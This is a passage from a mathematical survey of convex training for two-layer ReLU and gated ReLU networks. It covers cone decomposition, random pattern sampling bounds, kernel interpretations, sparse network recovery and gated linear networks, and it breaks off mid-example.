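which is exactly a group lasso. The exact programme's weight formula for vᵢ also turns each non-zero zᵢ into the weights of a gated unit. The equivalence holds for any convex loss and any list of gates, with one unit per gate, so there is no critical width to reach.

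The gated problem needs only one block per pattern instead of two, because zᵢ can point in any direction. It has no inequality constraints, but it has as many patterns as before. Removing constraints can only lower a minimum, so the gated optimum is a lower bound on the ReLU optimum when both problems use the same patterns.

### How many gated units it takes to fit the data

Freezing the whole first layer of a ReLU network, as in the first section, leaves one trained weight per unit, whereas a gated unit has d. Fitting n arbitrary targets generally takes at least n trained weights, so it requires at least n frozen units or at least n/d gated units.

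Fiat and colleagues prove that random gates come close to this minimum. If the inputs are random points on a sphere and n lies between d and a constant times d², then on the order of n/d units, up to a logarithmic factor, are enough for an exact fit with high probability, and gradient descent converges to one. The best comparable theorem for ReLU networks at the time required a width of order n²/d. For n = 10,000 points in d = 200 dimensions, n/d is 50 and n²/d is 500,000.

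In experiments, however, ReLU networks also needed only about n/d units, so the difference was in what researchers could prove. With k < n/d units and random targets of variance 1, the lowest error a gated network can reach averages about 1 − kd/n. ReLU networks did somewhat better, but their error stayed above 1 − 2kd/n. On this task, training the gates therefore reduced error no more than doubling the width of a gated network would.

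Random targets have no pattern to learn, so they are a poor test of whether trained gates are useful. ReLU networks predicted slightly better than gated ones on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, two standard sets of small images, and their advantage was clear on data that a single hyperplane can separate. Neither type did better than chance at computing the parity of 100 signs.

*Make Haste Slowly* (2025) examines which gates a ReLU network ends up with. A gated network that receives the ReLU network's gates reproduces its outputs throughout training, so one can study the choice of gates separately from the learning of the linear weights. In one of the paper's examples, two sets of gates suit the task, one giving a linear decision boundary and the other a nonlinear one. Which set allows faster learning depends on a parameter of the data, and trained ReLU networks switch from a linear to a nonlinear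 boundary at approximately the value where the faster set changes. In this example, at least, ReLU training finds the gates that make learning fast, which a network with fixed gates cannot do.

### The three-point example with fixed gates

Recall the inputs −1, 0 and 1 with targets 1, 0 and 1 and a constant feature. As the weight decay goes to zero, the best ReLU network is |x|, with total norm 2. A gated network can fit the same data with total norm √2 ≈ 1.41:

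- A unit that is on only at x = 1 has linear weights (½, ½) and outputs ½ + ½ = 1 there.
- A unit that is on only at x = −1 has linear weights (−½, ½) and also outputs 1 there.

Each weight vector has length 1/√2. A ReLU unit with weights (½, ½) would also be on at x = 0 and output ½ there instead of 0, so the cone constraint excludes these weights for the pattern 0 0 1.

A dual vector r again proves that the solution is optimal. For gated units, the dual constraint for each pattern requires the sum of rᵢxᵢ over the points where the gate is on to have length at most 1. Checking this takes one length computation per pattern, whereas the ReLU programme requires solving a small convex problem for each. We use r = (1, −2, 1)/√2, which is the ReLU certificate divided by √2. The sum is zero for the patterns 1 1 1 and 0 0 0, and for the other four patterns it is (±1, ±1)/√2, which has length 1.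 So r is feasible, and every exact fit has a total norm of at least r·y = √2.

With β = 0.1, the optimal loss is about 0.136 for the gated network and 0.185 for the ReLU network. Both losses go to zero as β does, but the ratio of the ReLU loss to the gated loss approaches √2.

The lower norm comes with a discontinuity between the data points. The gate vector g = (1, −½) produces the pattern 0 0 1, with its boundary at x = ½. Just below the boundary the unit outputs 0, and at the boundary it jumps to ½ · ½ + ½ = 0.75, while |x| is 0.5 there. Moving the boundary to any other position t between 0 and 1 changes the size of the jump to (1 + t)/2 but doesn't change the training loss. The training problem depends only on the patterns, so gates with the same pattern are interchangeable in training.

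If a ReLU network has total norm N, moving its input by a distance δ changes its output by at most Nδ. A gated network has no such bound, because its output can jump where a gate switches, however small its weights are.

### From gated units to ReLU units

Gated networks with free gates can represent every ReLU network by setting g = u in every unit. If the gates are fixed, they cannot represent all of them, because the network can bend or jump only at the boundaries set by its gates. On the training points, however, the gates affect the outputs only through their activation patterns, so a gated network whose gates cover the patterns of a ReLU network can produce the same outputs there.

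In the opposite direction, take a gated unit with pattern D and linear weights z, and let K be the cone of weight vectors that give a ReLU unit the same pattern. If z is not in K, no single ReLU unit with this pattern can replace the gated unit, but two can if z = v − w for some v and w in K. ReLU units with weights v and w and output weights 1 and −1 together produce DXv − DXw = DXz, which is the gated unit's output. Mishkin and colleagues call writing z this way a cone decomposition.

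Such a decomposition exists for every z if K contains a vector s that satisfies all the cone's inequalities strictly. For large enough t, the vector z + ts satisfies them too, and z = (z + ts) − ts. Replacing each gated unit in this way leaves the outputs on the training points unchanged and at most doubles the number of units.

Together with the theorem on fitting random points, this gives a way to find a ReLU network that fits n random points exactly using on the order of n/d units, up to a logarithmic factor. The method first fits a gated network by linear regression and then decomposes its weights by linear programming, both of which are convex problems.

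### Singular cones

Some patterns have no vector s that satisfies every inequality strictly. Mishkin and colleagues give the example of a unit that is on at the points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (−1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), where a value of exactly zero counts as on. The first three points require u₁ ≥ 0, u₂ ≥ 0 and u₁ + u₂ ≤ 0, so u₁ and u₂ must both be zero. The fourth requires u₃ ≥ 0, so the cone is only a ray along the third axis. They call a cone like this singular. Differences of its members fill only a line, so most weight vectors can't be written as such a difference.

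Singular cones are harmless for ReLU networks because each is contained in a non-singular one. In the example, switching the third point off gives the cone of all vectors with non-negative entries, which contains the ray. Vectors on the ray already give zero at the third point, so switching it off does not change their outputs.

A gated network can, however, use a singular pattern to fit data that no ReLU network can fit. Without constant terms, any two-layer ReLU network satisfies

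f(x) − f(−x) = Σⱼ αⱼ uⱼ·x,

which is linear in x. Suppose the data are the six points ±(1, 0), ±(0, 1) and ±(1, 1). The differences for the first two pairs must then add up to the difference for the third. With g = (0, 1) and u = (1, 0), a gated unit is on at both (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the three differences are 2, 0 and 1. No ReLU network of any width produces these outputs.

ReLU and gated ReLU networks are equivalent on the training data if there is no weight decay, the gates cover all the non-singular patterns, and no gate has a singular pattern. Mishkin and colleagues show that a suitable list of patterns always exists. Gates drawn from a Gaussian distribution avoid singular patterns with probability one, because each singular cone lies in a lower-dimensional subspace.

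### How much the norm can grow

With weight decay, a decomposition has a cost, since ‖v‖ + ‖w‖ is never less than ‖z‖. In the three-point example, the shortest decomposition is

(½, ½) = (1, 0) − (½, −½).

Both vectors on the right belong to the cone of the pattern 0 0 1, and their lengths total 1.71, compared with 0.71 for the original vector. But the second unit outputs ½ − ½ = 0 at x = 1 and is off at the other two points, so we can delete it without changing the fit, which leaves max(0, x). The same steps turn the other gated unit into max(0, −x), and the resulting network is the ReLU optimum |x|.

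Deleting the second unit changes the function beyond the data. With both units kept, the function is x for x between 0 and 1, and ½x + ½ for x above 1. Above 1 both ReLU units are on, so their difference is again the linear part of the gated unit.

Mishkin and colleagues prove that the shortest decomposition satisfies

‖v‖ + ‖w‖ ≤ (1 + 2κ)‖z‖,

where κ is the condition number of a matrix made from some of the data points, the ratio of its largest to its smallest non-zero singular value. To see where κ comes from, write v = z + w. Each data point then sets a lower limit on a weighted sum of the entries of w. The shortest w that respects all the limits is the shortest solution of the linear equations for the limits it exactly meets. The right-hand sides of these equations are at most the largest singular value times ‖z‖, and solving them divides by at most the smallest one. This gives ‖w‖ ≤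 κ‖z‖ and ‖v‖ ≤ (1 + κ)‖z‖. In the three-point example the bound allows the norm to grow by a factor of 6.2, and the actual factor is 2.4.

For the whole network, the ReLU optimum therefore exceeds the gated optimum by at most 2βκ Σᵢ ‖zᵢ‖, where κ is the largest value that can occur. This gap goes to zero as β does, but the ratio of the two optima need not approach 1.

No constant can replace κ for all data sets. Mishkin and colleagues consider the points (1, a) and (−1, a) with a > 0, a gate that is on at both, and z = (2, 0). Every vector in the cone has a second entry at least 1/a times the absolute value of its first, so the shortest decomposition of z is (1, 1/a) − (−1, 1/a). For a = 0.1, these two vectors have a combined length of about 20.1, roughly ten times the length of z. The combined length grows without limit as a goes to zero.

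The same example refutes another proposition in the paper, which says that the factor is at most 2 whenever the data points are linearly independent, since the two points are linearly independent for every a > 0. The proof works only if the points are orthogonal.

Splitting a unit within its own pattern can also give a larger norm than necessary. The gated unit outputs 2 at the first point and −2 at the second. The ReLU network 2 max(0, x₁) − 2 max(0, −x₁) uses two other patterns and produces the same outputs with a total norm of only 4, whatever a is. This example therefore doesn't rule out a universal constant when the ReLU network can use any patterns.

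It does not, as an example with two points on a line shows. The inputs are −ε and ε, with targets 0 and 1 and a constant feature. A gated unit that is on only at the second point fits the data with weights (0, 1), which have length 1. The output of a ReLU network with total norm N can change by at most 2εN between the two points, so N must be at least 1/(2ε), or 50 when ε = 0.01. The gated network doesn't need a large norm because its output can jump between the points.

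Data points this close together with different targets are rare in some models of data. Kim and Pilanci (2024) prove in *Convex Relaxations of ReLU Neural Networks Approximate Global Optima in Polynomial Time* that, for Gaussian inputs with a fixed ratio of points to dimensions, cone decomposition raises the total norm by a factor of at most order √(log 2n), with high probability in high dimensions. They use this to bound the error of convex training with randomly chosen patterns.

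### Guarantees at new inputs

Cone decomposition preserves outputs only at the training points, so results about other inputs need further assumptions. Fiat and colleagues give a case where predictions at new points are exact. Suppose the data lie in very tight clusters, and the targets in each cluster follow their own linear function. With high probability, no random gate boundary cuts through a cluster, so all points in a cluster activate the same units and the network is linear there. A network that fits the training data exactly is then also correct at any new point in the cluster that is a linear combination of the cluster's training points. The number of units needed depends on the number of clusters, not the number of data points.

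They also compare the two types of network on new data when ReLU training hardly moves the hidden weights. Many proofs that gradient descent can fit the data with very wide ReLU networks rely on the weights moving this little. If each hidden weight vector moves by at most ε, few inputs end up on the other side of a unit's boundary. A sufficiently wide gated network with its gates fixed at their starting values can then achieve an expected loss that exceeds that of the best such ReLU network by at most a term proportional to √ε. This result covers only ReLU networks whose gates barely change during training.

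Zheng (2026), in *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs*, controls the conversion error over the whole input distribution. The result requires Gaussian inputs and networks with no constant terms and only non-negative output weights. The algorithm first estimates the directions of the hidden weight vectors and places circular cones around them at several scales. It then solves a convex problem with cone constraints and converts the solution into a ReLU network. A penalty that depends on each cone's scale keeps the average conversion error small. The procedure takes time polynomial in the dimension, the width and the inverse of the desired error, even if some hidden directions are almost identical.

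### Gates as kernels

A kernel method measures how similar two inputs are with a kernel function k(x, x′), and predicts with a weighted sum of the similarities between a new input and the training points. Each gate defines a kernel whose value is x·x′ if the gate is on for both inputs and zero otherwise. On the training set, the kernel's values form the matrix Kᵢ = DᵢXXᵀDᵢ. *Fixing the NTK* (Dwaraknath, Ergen and Pilanci, 2023) shows that training a gated network amounts to learning a weight for each of these kernels.

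The derivation rests on the identity

‖z‖ = min over η > 0 of ½(‖z‖²/η + η),

where the minimum is at η = ‖z‖ (for z = 0, the expression only approaches its lowest value, as η goes to zero). Replacing every ‖zᵢ‖ in the group lasso in this way gives a joint minimisation over the blocks zᵢ and the numbers ηᵢ. If the ηᵢ stay fixed, the penalty on zᵢ is a multiple of ‖zᵢ‖², and the problem is the same as regression with the single kernel Σᵢ ηᵢKᵢ. Minimising over the ηᵢ as well means choosing the best such kernel for the data, which is known as multiple kernel learning. A gate whose weight goes to zero drops out of the network.

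The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is a particular choice of these weights. It describes what happens when the width of a suitably scaled network grows without limit and gradient descent takes extremely small steps: training then behaves like a kernel method whose kernel never changes. For a gated network with Gaussian gates, this kernel is

H(x, x′) = (½ − θ/2π) x·x′,

where θ is the angle between x and x′. The factor in brackets is the probability that a random gate is on for both inputs. So the NTK is the average of the gate kernels over all random gates. On the training data, gates with the same pattern have the same kernel matrix, and the average becomes Σᵢ pᵢKᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that a random gate has the pattern Dᵢ. These weights depend on the inputs but not on the targets.

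In the three-point example, the patterns 1 1 1 and 0 0 0 each have probability ¼, and the other four each have probability ⅛. A quarter of the weight therefore goes to a pattern that contributes nothing. Training the gated network instead puts half the weight on each of the two patterns that are on at a single outer point. The two choices of weights compare as follows when the data are fitted exactly:

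| | NTK weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern 1 1 1 | ¼ | 0 |
| Patterns 1 1 0 and 0 1 1 | ⅛ each | 0 |
| Patterns 1 0 0 and 0 0 1 | ⅛ each | ½ each |
| Pattern 0 0 0 | ¼ | 0 |
| Total norm of the fit | 1.73 | 1.41 |

At x = ½, the NTK predicts about 0.42. It has no jump there, because it averages over gates with boundaries in all positions.

The NTK is one of the kernels available to the gated network, so it cannot achieve a lower training objective than the learned kernel. Dwaraknath and colleagues start from the NTK weights, then alternate between solving the regression problem and setting each ηᵢ to the new length ‖zᵢ‖ plus a small constant. In their experiments on small artificial data sets, this converged to the group lasso optimum, which the NTK weights had not reached.

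These results concern the training set. The NTK equals the weighted sum of a finite list of gate kernels at the training points, but between those points the sum depends on which gate represents each pattern. Dwaraknath and colleagues also bound the error of the group lasso when the targets come from a ReLU network plus random noise. This error is the distance between the fitted and noise-free outputs at the training inputs, and they state that they have no generalisation results for a test set. Fiat and colleagues prove a bound for new data that shrinks roughly like 1/n if the target belongs to the function space of the NTK. But their bound applies to very wide gated networks fitted with the smallest sum of squared weights, so it does not show whether learning the kernel weights improves predictions.

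The available evidence on that point is experimental. On 33 small classification data sets, Dwaraknath and colleagues found that the learned weights gave higher test accuracy than the NTK on 19 and lower accuracy on 7, with 7 ties. None of the data sets has more than 1,000 examples, and a quarter of each served as the test set, so some of the individual differences could be due to chance. On an Australian credit data set, accuracy was much lower with the learned weights (74%) than with the NTK (100%).

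## Sampling the gates at random

Solving either the exact programme or its gated version requires a list of activation patterns. The full list is usually far too long to write down, so researchers sample patterns at random and ignore the rest.

### Drawing the patterns

*Randomized Geometric Algebra Methods for Convex Neural Networks* (2024) describes the common procedure:

1. Draw k gate vectors g₁, …, g_k whose entries are independent standard normal numbers.
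2. For each gate vector, record the training points at which gᵢ·x ≥ 0.
3. Solve the convex programme with only these patterns.

If step 3 keeps the cone constraints, the sampled programme is the full programme with the blocks for unsampled patterns set to zero. Its optimum therefore cannot be lower than the full programme's, and the weight formula turns its solution into a ReLU network with the same loss. The gated version drops the constraints, so its optimum can be above or below the ReLU optimum: leaving out patterns can raise the minimum, and dropping the constraints can lower it.

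The probability of drawing a pattern is the share of all directions that lie in its cone. In the three-point example, the best exact fit is |x|, with units (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Each unit lies on the border between two cones, so (1, 0) can use pattern 0 1 1 or 0 0 1, and (−1, 0) can use 1 1 0 or 1 0 0. Each pair has a total probability of ¼. The probability that k sampled gates include no usable pattern for at least one unit is therefore 2(¾)ᵏ − (½)ᵏ, which is 44% for five gates, 11% for ten and 0.6% for twenty.

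Suppose the sample contains 1 1 1 and 0 1 1 but neither pattern for (−1, 0). The programme can still fit the data exactly, with

max(0, ½ − ½x) − max(0, ½ + ½x) + 2 max(0, x),

but the total norm rises from 2 to 2 + √2 ≈ 3.41. The dual vector (1 + √2, −2 − √2, 1) proves that no network with these patterns does better.

### When the sample loses nothing

Mishkin and colleagues prove that sampling does not worsen the optimum if the network is wide enough to represent the programme's solution and the sample contains the patterns of all the units in an optimal network. Some optimal network has at most n units, so the sample needs at most n patterns, but identifying them requires solving the full problem.

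Wang and colleagues test a solution afterwards by checking the optimality conditions of the full programme, which takes polynomial time for data of fixed rank. But the conditions cover every pattern, so the test becomes impractical on the same data as the full programme does.

*Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (Feng and Pilanci, 2026) cites Mishkin and colleagues as showing that the sampled programme has the same optimum "under mild conditions". These conditions are hard to meet with random gates. With 300 points in ten dimensions, there are up to 9.6 × 10¹⁶ patterns, so the average pattern has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷. A sample of any practical size will miss the optimal patterns unless their cones are unusually large.

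A sample without the optimal patterns may still contain good substitutes, so the increase in loss is a more useful measure than whether the sample includes those patterns. *Efficient Global Optimization of Two-layer ReLU Networks* (Bai, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) proposes an approximate method with a guarantee for widths of at least n/ξ, where ξ is a chosen error threshold. Kim and Pilanci object that the guarantee requires very wide networks and leaves the error relative to the optimum unclear.

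### The theorem of Kim and Pilanci

Let p be the lowest training loss of a ReLU network with m hidden units, and let p̃ be the optimum of the sampled programme with m/2 random patterns and the cone constraints. Kim and Pilanci make these assumptions:

- The entries of X are independent standard normal numbers.
- The ratio n/d equals a constant c ≥ 1, and d is "sufficiently large".
- The width m is at least the larger of m* and 320(√c + 1)² log(n/δ), where δ is part of the allowed probability of failure.
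- The weight decay β is small enough that the zero network is not the best gated network. (The paper prints this condition with the inequality reversed.)

Then, with high probability,

p ≤ p̃ ≤ 2√20 (√c + 1)(2 + 200c√(c log 2n)) · p.

For fixed c, the factor grows like √(log n). An interior-point method solves the sampled programme in time of order d³m³, which is polynomial in every size. The exact programme's running time has the rank in the exponent. The sampled programme's polynomial running time does not contradict the hardness results, which are about worst-case data.

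The condition m ≥ m* is unnecessary. A network narrower than m* cannot have a lower loss than the full programme, and m/2 patterns with two blocks each produce at most m units, so both inequalities hold for any width above the logarithmic term.

### How the proof works

The proof begins with gated networks. Let H be the average of the gate kernel matrix DXXᵀD over random gates D. This average is the neural tangent kernel on the training points. Let ρ be the largest eigenvalue of XXᵀ divided by the smallest eigenvalue of H. If ρ is finite, then by a matrix concentration inequality, the kernel matrices of 2ρ log(n/δ) random gates add up to an invertible matrix with probability at least 1 − δ. The matrix [D₁X, D₂X, …] then has rank n, so the gated network can fit any labels. For Gaussian data, ρ is at most 20(√c + 1)², so the number of gates only has to grow like log n.

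The next step compares the sampled gated optimum with the one for all patterns:

- For an upper bound on the sampled optimum, Kim and Pilanci give every sampled gate kernel the same weight. With four times as many gates as before, the resulting kernel regression shows that the optimum is at most √2 β‖y‖ divided by the square root of the smallest eigenvalue of H.
- For a lower bound on the full optimum, they shrink the label vector y until it satisfies all the dual constraints. This gives at least ½β‖y‖ divided by the square root of the largest eigenvalue of XXᵀ.

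The ratio of the two bounds is 2√(2ρ), which does not depend on β or the number of patterns P. This result requires the group lasso penalty. With a penalty on squared lengths instead, spreading the weights over more gates keeps lowering the penalty, and the optimum shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of gates. The gap between a small sample and the full list then grows with P.

It remains to restore the cone constraints by cone decomposition. For a unit vector z, Kim and Pilanci call the smallest possible ‖v‖ + ‖w‖ with z = v − w and both vectors in the cone the cone's sharpness. Suppose that some vector u of length at most 1 lies so far inside the cone that |u·xᵢ| ≥ ε|z·xᵢ| at every training point. Then u + εz and u − εz are both in the cone, and

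z = ½(u/ε + z) − ½(u/ε − z)

is a decomposition with total length at most 1 + 1/ε.

The gate vector g is a poor choice for u, because the closest of n random points lies only about 1/n from the gate's boundary. Kim and Pilanci use Gordon's comparison inequality, a tool for optimisation problems with Gaussian matrices, to show that a much better u exists for every z at once. This bounds the sharpness by 2 + 200c√(c log 2n).

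### Putting numbers in

The table shows the formulas' values at δ = 0.05. The last column uses the dimensions of an experiment in which Kim and Pilanci used about 30 units.

| | n = 1,000, d = 1,000 | n = 300, d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic width term | 12,700 | 117,000 |
| Sharpness bound | 550 | 83,000 |
| Bound on p̃/p | 9,900 | 4.8 million |

For c = 1, the logarithmic width term exceeds n until n reaches about 16,000. Below that, a width of n is enough for the exact theorem, so sampling reduces the number of patterns but not the number of units.

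The theorem requires many more gates than necessary. When n = d = 1,000 and the data points are linearly independent, each gate can fit any labels on the points where it is on. A gated network can then fit all the labels if every point activates at least one gate. Fifteen random gates achieve this with probability at least 97%, whereas the general argument requires about 1,600 gates and the theorem 6,300.

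Of the factor of 9,900, sampling contributes about 18 and the cone constraints about 550. If the labels are ±1, the bounds in the proof guarantee a loss of at most about 2,500β. The zero network has a loss of 500, so the guarantee improves on it only for β below about 0.2. Yet the zero network is not optimal until β is at least about 500. (For the unit vector u in the direction of Xᵀy, the numbers y·max(0, Xu) and y·max(0, −Xu) differ by ‖Xᵀy‖ ≈ 1,000, so one of them has an absolute value of at least 500.)

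The proof also does not cover this case, because it requires d to be "sufficiently large" and 1,000 is too small. One step requires the squared length of every data point to be within 0.13% of d when n = 1,000 and c = 1, but the typical deviation at d = 1,000 is 4.5%. With n = d, the condition becomes likely only when d reaches the hundreds of millions. A more careful proof might need far fewer dimensions.

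The theorem shows that approximate training takes polynomial time for large Gaussian data sets, but it gives no useful guarantee at ordinary sizes. Feng and Pilanci nevertheless write that Kim and Pilanci "prove that the difference is negligible". As Kim and Pilanci point out, the difference p̃ − p goes to zero as β does. But p typically goes to zero too, and the bound on the ratio does not improve. Feng and Pilanci also apply the sampled programme to features computed by a language model, for which the Gaussian assumption is unjustified.

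For a given data set, the lower bound in the proof is more useful than the theorem. Any vector r of length at most β divided by the square root of the largest eigenvalue of XXᵀ satisfies all the dual constraints, whatever the patterns are. Shrinking the residuals of the sampled solution to this length therefore gives a lower bound on the loss without listing the patterns. The bound may be loose, but it needs no assumptions about the data.

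### Stationary points as sampled programmes

Gradient descent on an ordinary ReLU network also ends up with a small subset of the patterns. Wang and colleagues prove that every stationary point is a global optimum of the convex programme restricted to the network's own patterns. They use Clarke's definition of a stationary point, which allows for the kinks of the ReLU by requiring that zero be an average of the gradients found arbitrarily close to the point.

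The argument is short if no training point lies exactly on a unit's boundary. Take a unit with weights u and α and pattern D, and let r be the vector of residuals. Setting both derivatives of the loss to zero gives

αXᵀDr = βu and r·DXu = βα.

Taking the dot product of the first equation with u and multiplying the second by α gives ‖u‖² = α². The first equation then becomes XᵀDr = βu/‖u‖ for positive α and XᵀDr = −βu/‖u‖ for negative α. This is the optimality condition for the unit's block in the convex programme. In a convex problem, such conditions guarantee a global optimum.

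Two active units with the same pattern and output sign must therefore point in the same direction. The gap between a stationary point and the global optimum is exactly the increase in the optimal objective caused by restricting the network to its own patterns.

Kim and Pilanci use this result to extend their theorem to gradient descent. They assume that fewer than half of the units' patterns change between the random start and the stationary point, and that those that change are a random selection. The unchanged patterns are then a random sample of at least m/2 patterns, so the theorem applies to them. Since the network at the stationary point is optimal for a list of patterns that includes this sample, its loss is also within a factor of order √(log n) of the optimum.

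The evidence for this assumption consists of Kim and Pilanci's own measurements with the squared error on random data and MNIST, and an earlier theorem by Li and Liang, which shows that most patterns stay the same for a limited number of training steps with the cross-entropy loss. But training determines which patterns change, so those that remain need not be a random sample. Weight decay also drives superfluous units to zero, where they no longer have a pattern. In addition, each active pattern imposes an equation on the n residuals, so a stationary point normally has at most n different active patterns. With n = d = 1,000, at least 6,300 patterns would have to remain, which is well above this limit of 1,000.

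The assumption also excludes training in which the network finds better gates along the way, as in *Make Haste Slowly*.

### How many patterns are enough in practice

In experiments, much smaller samples work well. Kim and Pilanci solved the sampled programme for 300 points in ten dimensions, varying the number of patterns and the strength of weight decay. They report that about 30 units are enough to optimise the objective well. Thirty is also n/d, the smallest number of gated units with as many weights as there are data points. The full programme is too large to solve here, so the experiment can show where extra random patterns stop helping, but not how far the result is from the true optimum.

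Mishkin and colleagues measured test accuracy instead, on a small data set about primary tumours. They drew 10, 100 or 1,000 patterns, repeated each draw ten times, and trained ReLU and gated networks with a range of weight decay strengths. Even with few patterns, the spread of accuracies was stable across these strengths. Accuracy rose and then fell as weight decay increased, and sparse networks did best. Test accuracy matters more for prediction than training loss does, but stable test accuracy doesn't show that the training loss was close to optimal.

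The comparison with stochastic gradient descent in the first section is only limited evidence for random sampling, because the convex solver's list contained 100 random patterns plus every pattern that had appeared during the gradient descent runs. Mishkin and colleagues added the gradient descent patterns so that the convex programme could represent the networks found by gradient descent. The experiment therefore shows that convex optimisation makes better use of those patterns, but it doesn't show that 100 random patterns would have been enough.

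### Recovering a sparse network

If each hidden unit uses only a few of the inputs, there are far fewer possible patterns. With 1,000 points and 100 inputs, units with two non-zero weights can produce at most 9.9 million patterns in total, and units with three can produce at most 1.6 × 10¹¹.

Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci (2025), in *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks*, study whether one can recover an unknown two-layer ReLU network with at most s non-zero hidden weights from its outputs. They assume that the inputs are Gaussian and that either the hidden weights are all −1, 0 or 1, or the output weights are all ±1. They show that, with enough data and some further restrictions, the gate patterns are very likely to meet two requirements: each pattern is on at no less than a fixed share of the points, and any two patterns differ at no less than a fixed share.

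Their method, iterative hard thresholding, works on the gated network with all the sparse patterns. It repeatedly takes a gradient step on the squared error, keeps the largest weights, and sets the others to zero. It keeps at least 32s weights, and more if the columns of [D₁X, D₂X, …] are strongly correlated. The theorem guarantees that the weights converge to those of the unknown network, with an error that shrinks geometrically, and that memory use grows with the number of non-zero weights.

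As stated, however, the theorem has a counterexample. Its proof relies on a lemma that any small set of columns is far from linearly dependent. But a gate and its opposite are on at complementary sets of points, so their patterns satisfy DX + D′X = X. Two such pairs therefore give four linearly dependent columns for each input coordinate. Suppose the unknown network is max(0, x₁) + max(0, −x₁) = |x₁|. A gated network can also produce |x₁| by giving x₁ a weight of 2 where x₁ ≥ 0, and a weight of −1 under each of the gates x₂ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≤ 0. This takes three weights instead of two, which the method allows because it keeps at least 64. Both solutions have zero error, so if the method starts at the second one, it stays there. The function is still correct in this example, so a weaker theorem that guarantees recovering only the function may be true.

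The experiments differ from the theorem in any case, because they start from random gates and update them during training. Fridovich-Keil and Pilanci compare their method with iterative magnitude pruning, which trains a full network and then repeatedly removes the smallest weights and retrains. The results for handwritten digits include:

| Task | Hidden units | Non-zero weights | Thresholding | Pruning |
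|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 | 98.85% in 1.2 s | 50% in 28 s |
| 0 or 1 | 100 | 100 | 99.2% in 8.4 s | 77.7% in 21 s |
| All ten digits | 10 | 1,000 | 88.7% in 219 s | 77.7% in 69 s |

A single pixel is enough to tell a 0 from a 1 almost perfectly, so a pruned network that does no better than chance has probably lost its useful connections. On the larger task, which is more informative, thresholding was more accurate but took three times as long.

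## Gated linear networks: a convex problem in every neuron

The gated ReLU networks of the last two sections have one hidden layer, so a single convex problem can determine all their weights. With more layers, the weights of different layers multiply each other, and training is no longer convex even if the gates are fixed. Gated linear networks (GLNs) can have many layers, but they replace the shared training problem with a separate one for each neuron. Every neuron predicts the target itself and adjusts its weights to improve its own prediction.

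Gated linear networks (GLNs) come from data compression. The PAQ compression programs predict each bit of a file by combining the predictions of many simple models in a network whose neurons learn separately. *Online Learning with Gated Linear Networks* (Veness, Lattimore and colleagues, 2017) generalised these programs and proved guarantees for them. *Gated Linear Networks* (Veness, Lattimore and colleagues, 2019; published in 2021) then presented GLNs as a general alternative to backpropagation, the standard method of passing error signals back through a network.

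### How a neuron mixes predictions

The basic GLN predicts a target x that is either 0 or 1. Each neuron receives d probabilities p₁, …, p_d that x = 1. It converts them to log-odds, logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), takes a weighted sum, and converts the result back with the sigmoid σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ):

q = σ(Σᵢ wᵢ logit(pᵢ)) = ∏ᵢ pᵢ^wᵢ / (∏ᵢ pᵢ^wᵢ + ∏ᵢ (1 − pᵢ)^wᵢ)

This is geometric mixing. If every weight is 1/d, the products are geometric means. An input with weight zero has no effect, and a negative weight reverses an input's prediction.

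The loss is −log q if x = 1 and −log(1 − q) if x = 0. If ℓ is the vector of log-odds from the previous layer and s = w·ℓ, these losses equal log(1 + e⁻ˢ) and log(1 + eˢ). Both are convex in s, and s is linear in w, so the loss is convex in w. Its gradient is (q − x)ℓ. Each neuron therefore performs logistic regression with ℓ as its features.

### How the gates choose the weights

Each neuron has a table of weight vectors, and fixed gates select one for each example. As in a gated ReLU, each gate is a hyperplane that divides the space of original inputs z, but here each side has its own weights. With m hyperplanes, the table has 2ᵐ entries.

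Veness and colleagues draw the hyperplanes at random, with directions uniform on the sphere and offsets from a standard normal distribution. Inputs that point in similar directions then tend to select the same weights.

After each example, the neuron updates only the selected vector:

w ← clip(w − η(q − x)ℓ)

Here η is the learning rate, and clipping keeps every weight between −b and b. The network also clips all probabilities to the range [ε, 1 − ε]. The first layer usually receives the input features squashed into this range, and every layer receives a constant probability as an extra input. Each neuron's update depends only on its own inputs and the target, so the network can predict and learn in a single forward pass.

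### One example, step by step

Take the input z = (2, −1) with target 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and no constant input. Applying the sigmoid to the features gives the probabilities 0.881 and 0.269, whose log-odds are again 2 and −1. The first layer has two neurons with one gate each:

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | z₁ ≥ 0: yes | z₁ + z₂ ≥ 2: no |
| Selected weights | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.6) |
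| Weighted sum of log-odds | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Prediction q | 0.622 | 0.450 |
| Gradient (q − 1)·(2, −1) | (−0.755, 0.378) | (−1.100, 0.550) |
| New weights | (0.576, 0.462) | (0.310, 0.545) |
| Prediction with new weights | 0.666 | 0.519 |

Both neurons have moved towards the target. A's weights for z₁ < 0 and B's weights for z₁ + z₂ ≥ 2 have not changed.

Suppose an output neuron with selected weights (1, 0.5) receives the original predictions 0.622 and 0.450. Their log-odds are 0.5 and −0.2, so its weighted sum is 0.4 and its prediction is 0.599. It then updates its own weights and sends nothing back to A and B.

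The logit in the second layer cancels the sigmoid in the first, so the same prediction follows from a single weight vector:

1 · (0.5, 0.5) + 0.5 · (0.2, 0.6) = (0.6, 0.8), and (0.6, 0.8)·(2, −1) = 0.4.

For any given input, a GLN of any depth is linear in the log-odds unless clipping occurs, so the weights of its layers combine into a single set. Without gates, the network would therefore be no more expressive than one neuron. Veness and colleagues plot the combined weights of digit classifiers as images showing which pixels matter, and the shapes of the digits are visible in them.

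### What is convex and what is not

Each neuron's loss is convex in its selected weights when its inputs are fixed. The first layer's inputs for each example never change. In later layers, the inputs change while the earlier layers are still learning, so each neuron's loss function changes too.

The output neuron's loss is not jointly convex in the weights of all layers, because those weights multiply each other, as in the first section's one-point example.

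GLN training does not try to minimise this joint loss, and the price is that neurons cannot cooperate. Veness and colleagues show this with inputs spread evenly over a square centred on the origin, where the target is 1 if z₁ and z₂ have the same sign and 0 otherwise. Each neuron has one gate, which checks the sign of either z₁ or z₂. A good solution exists:

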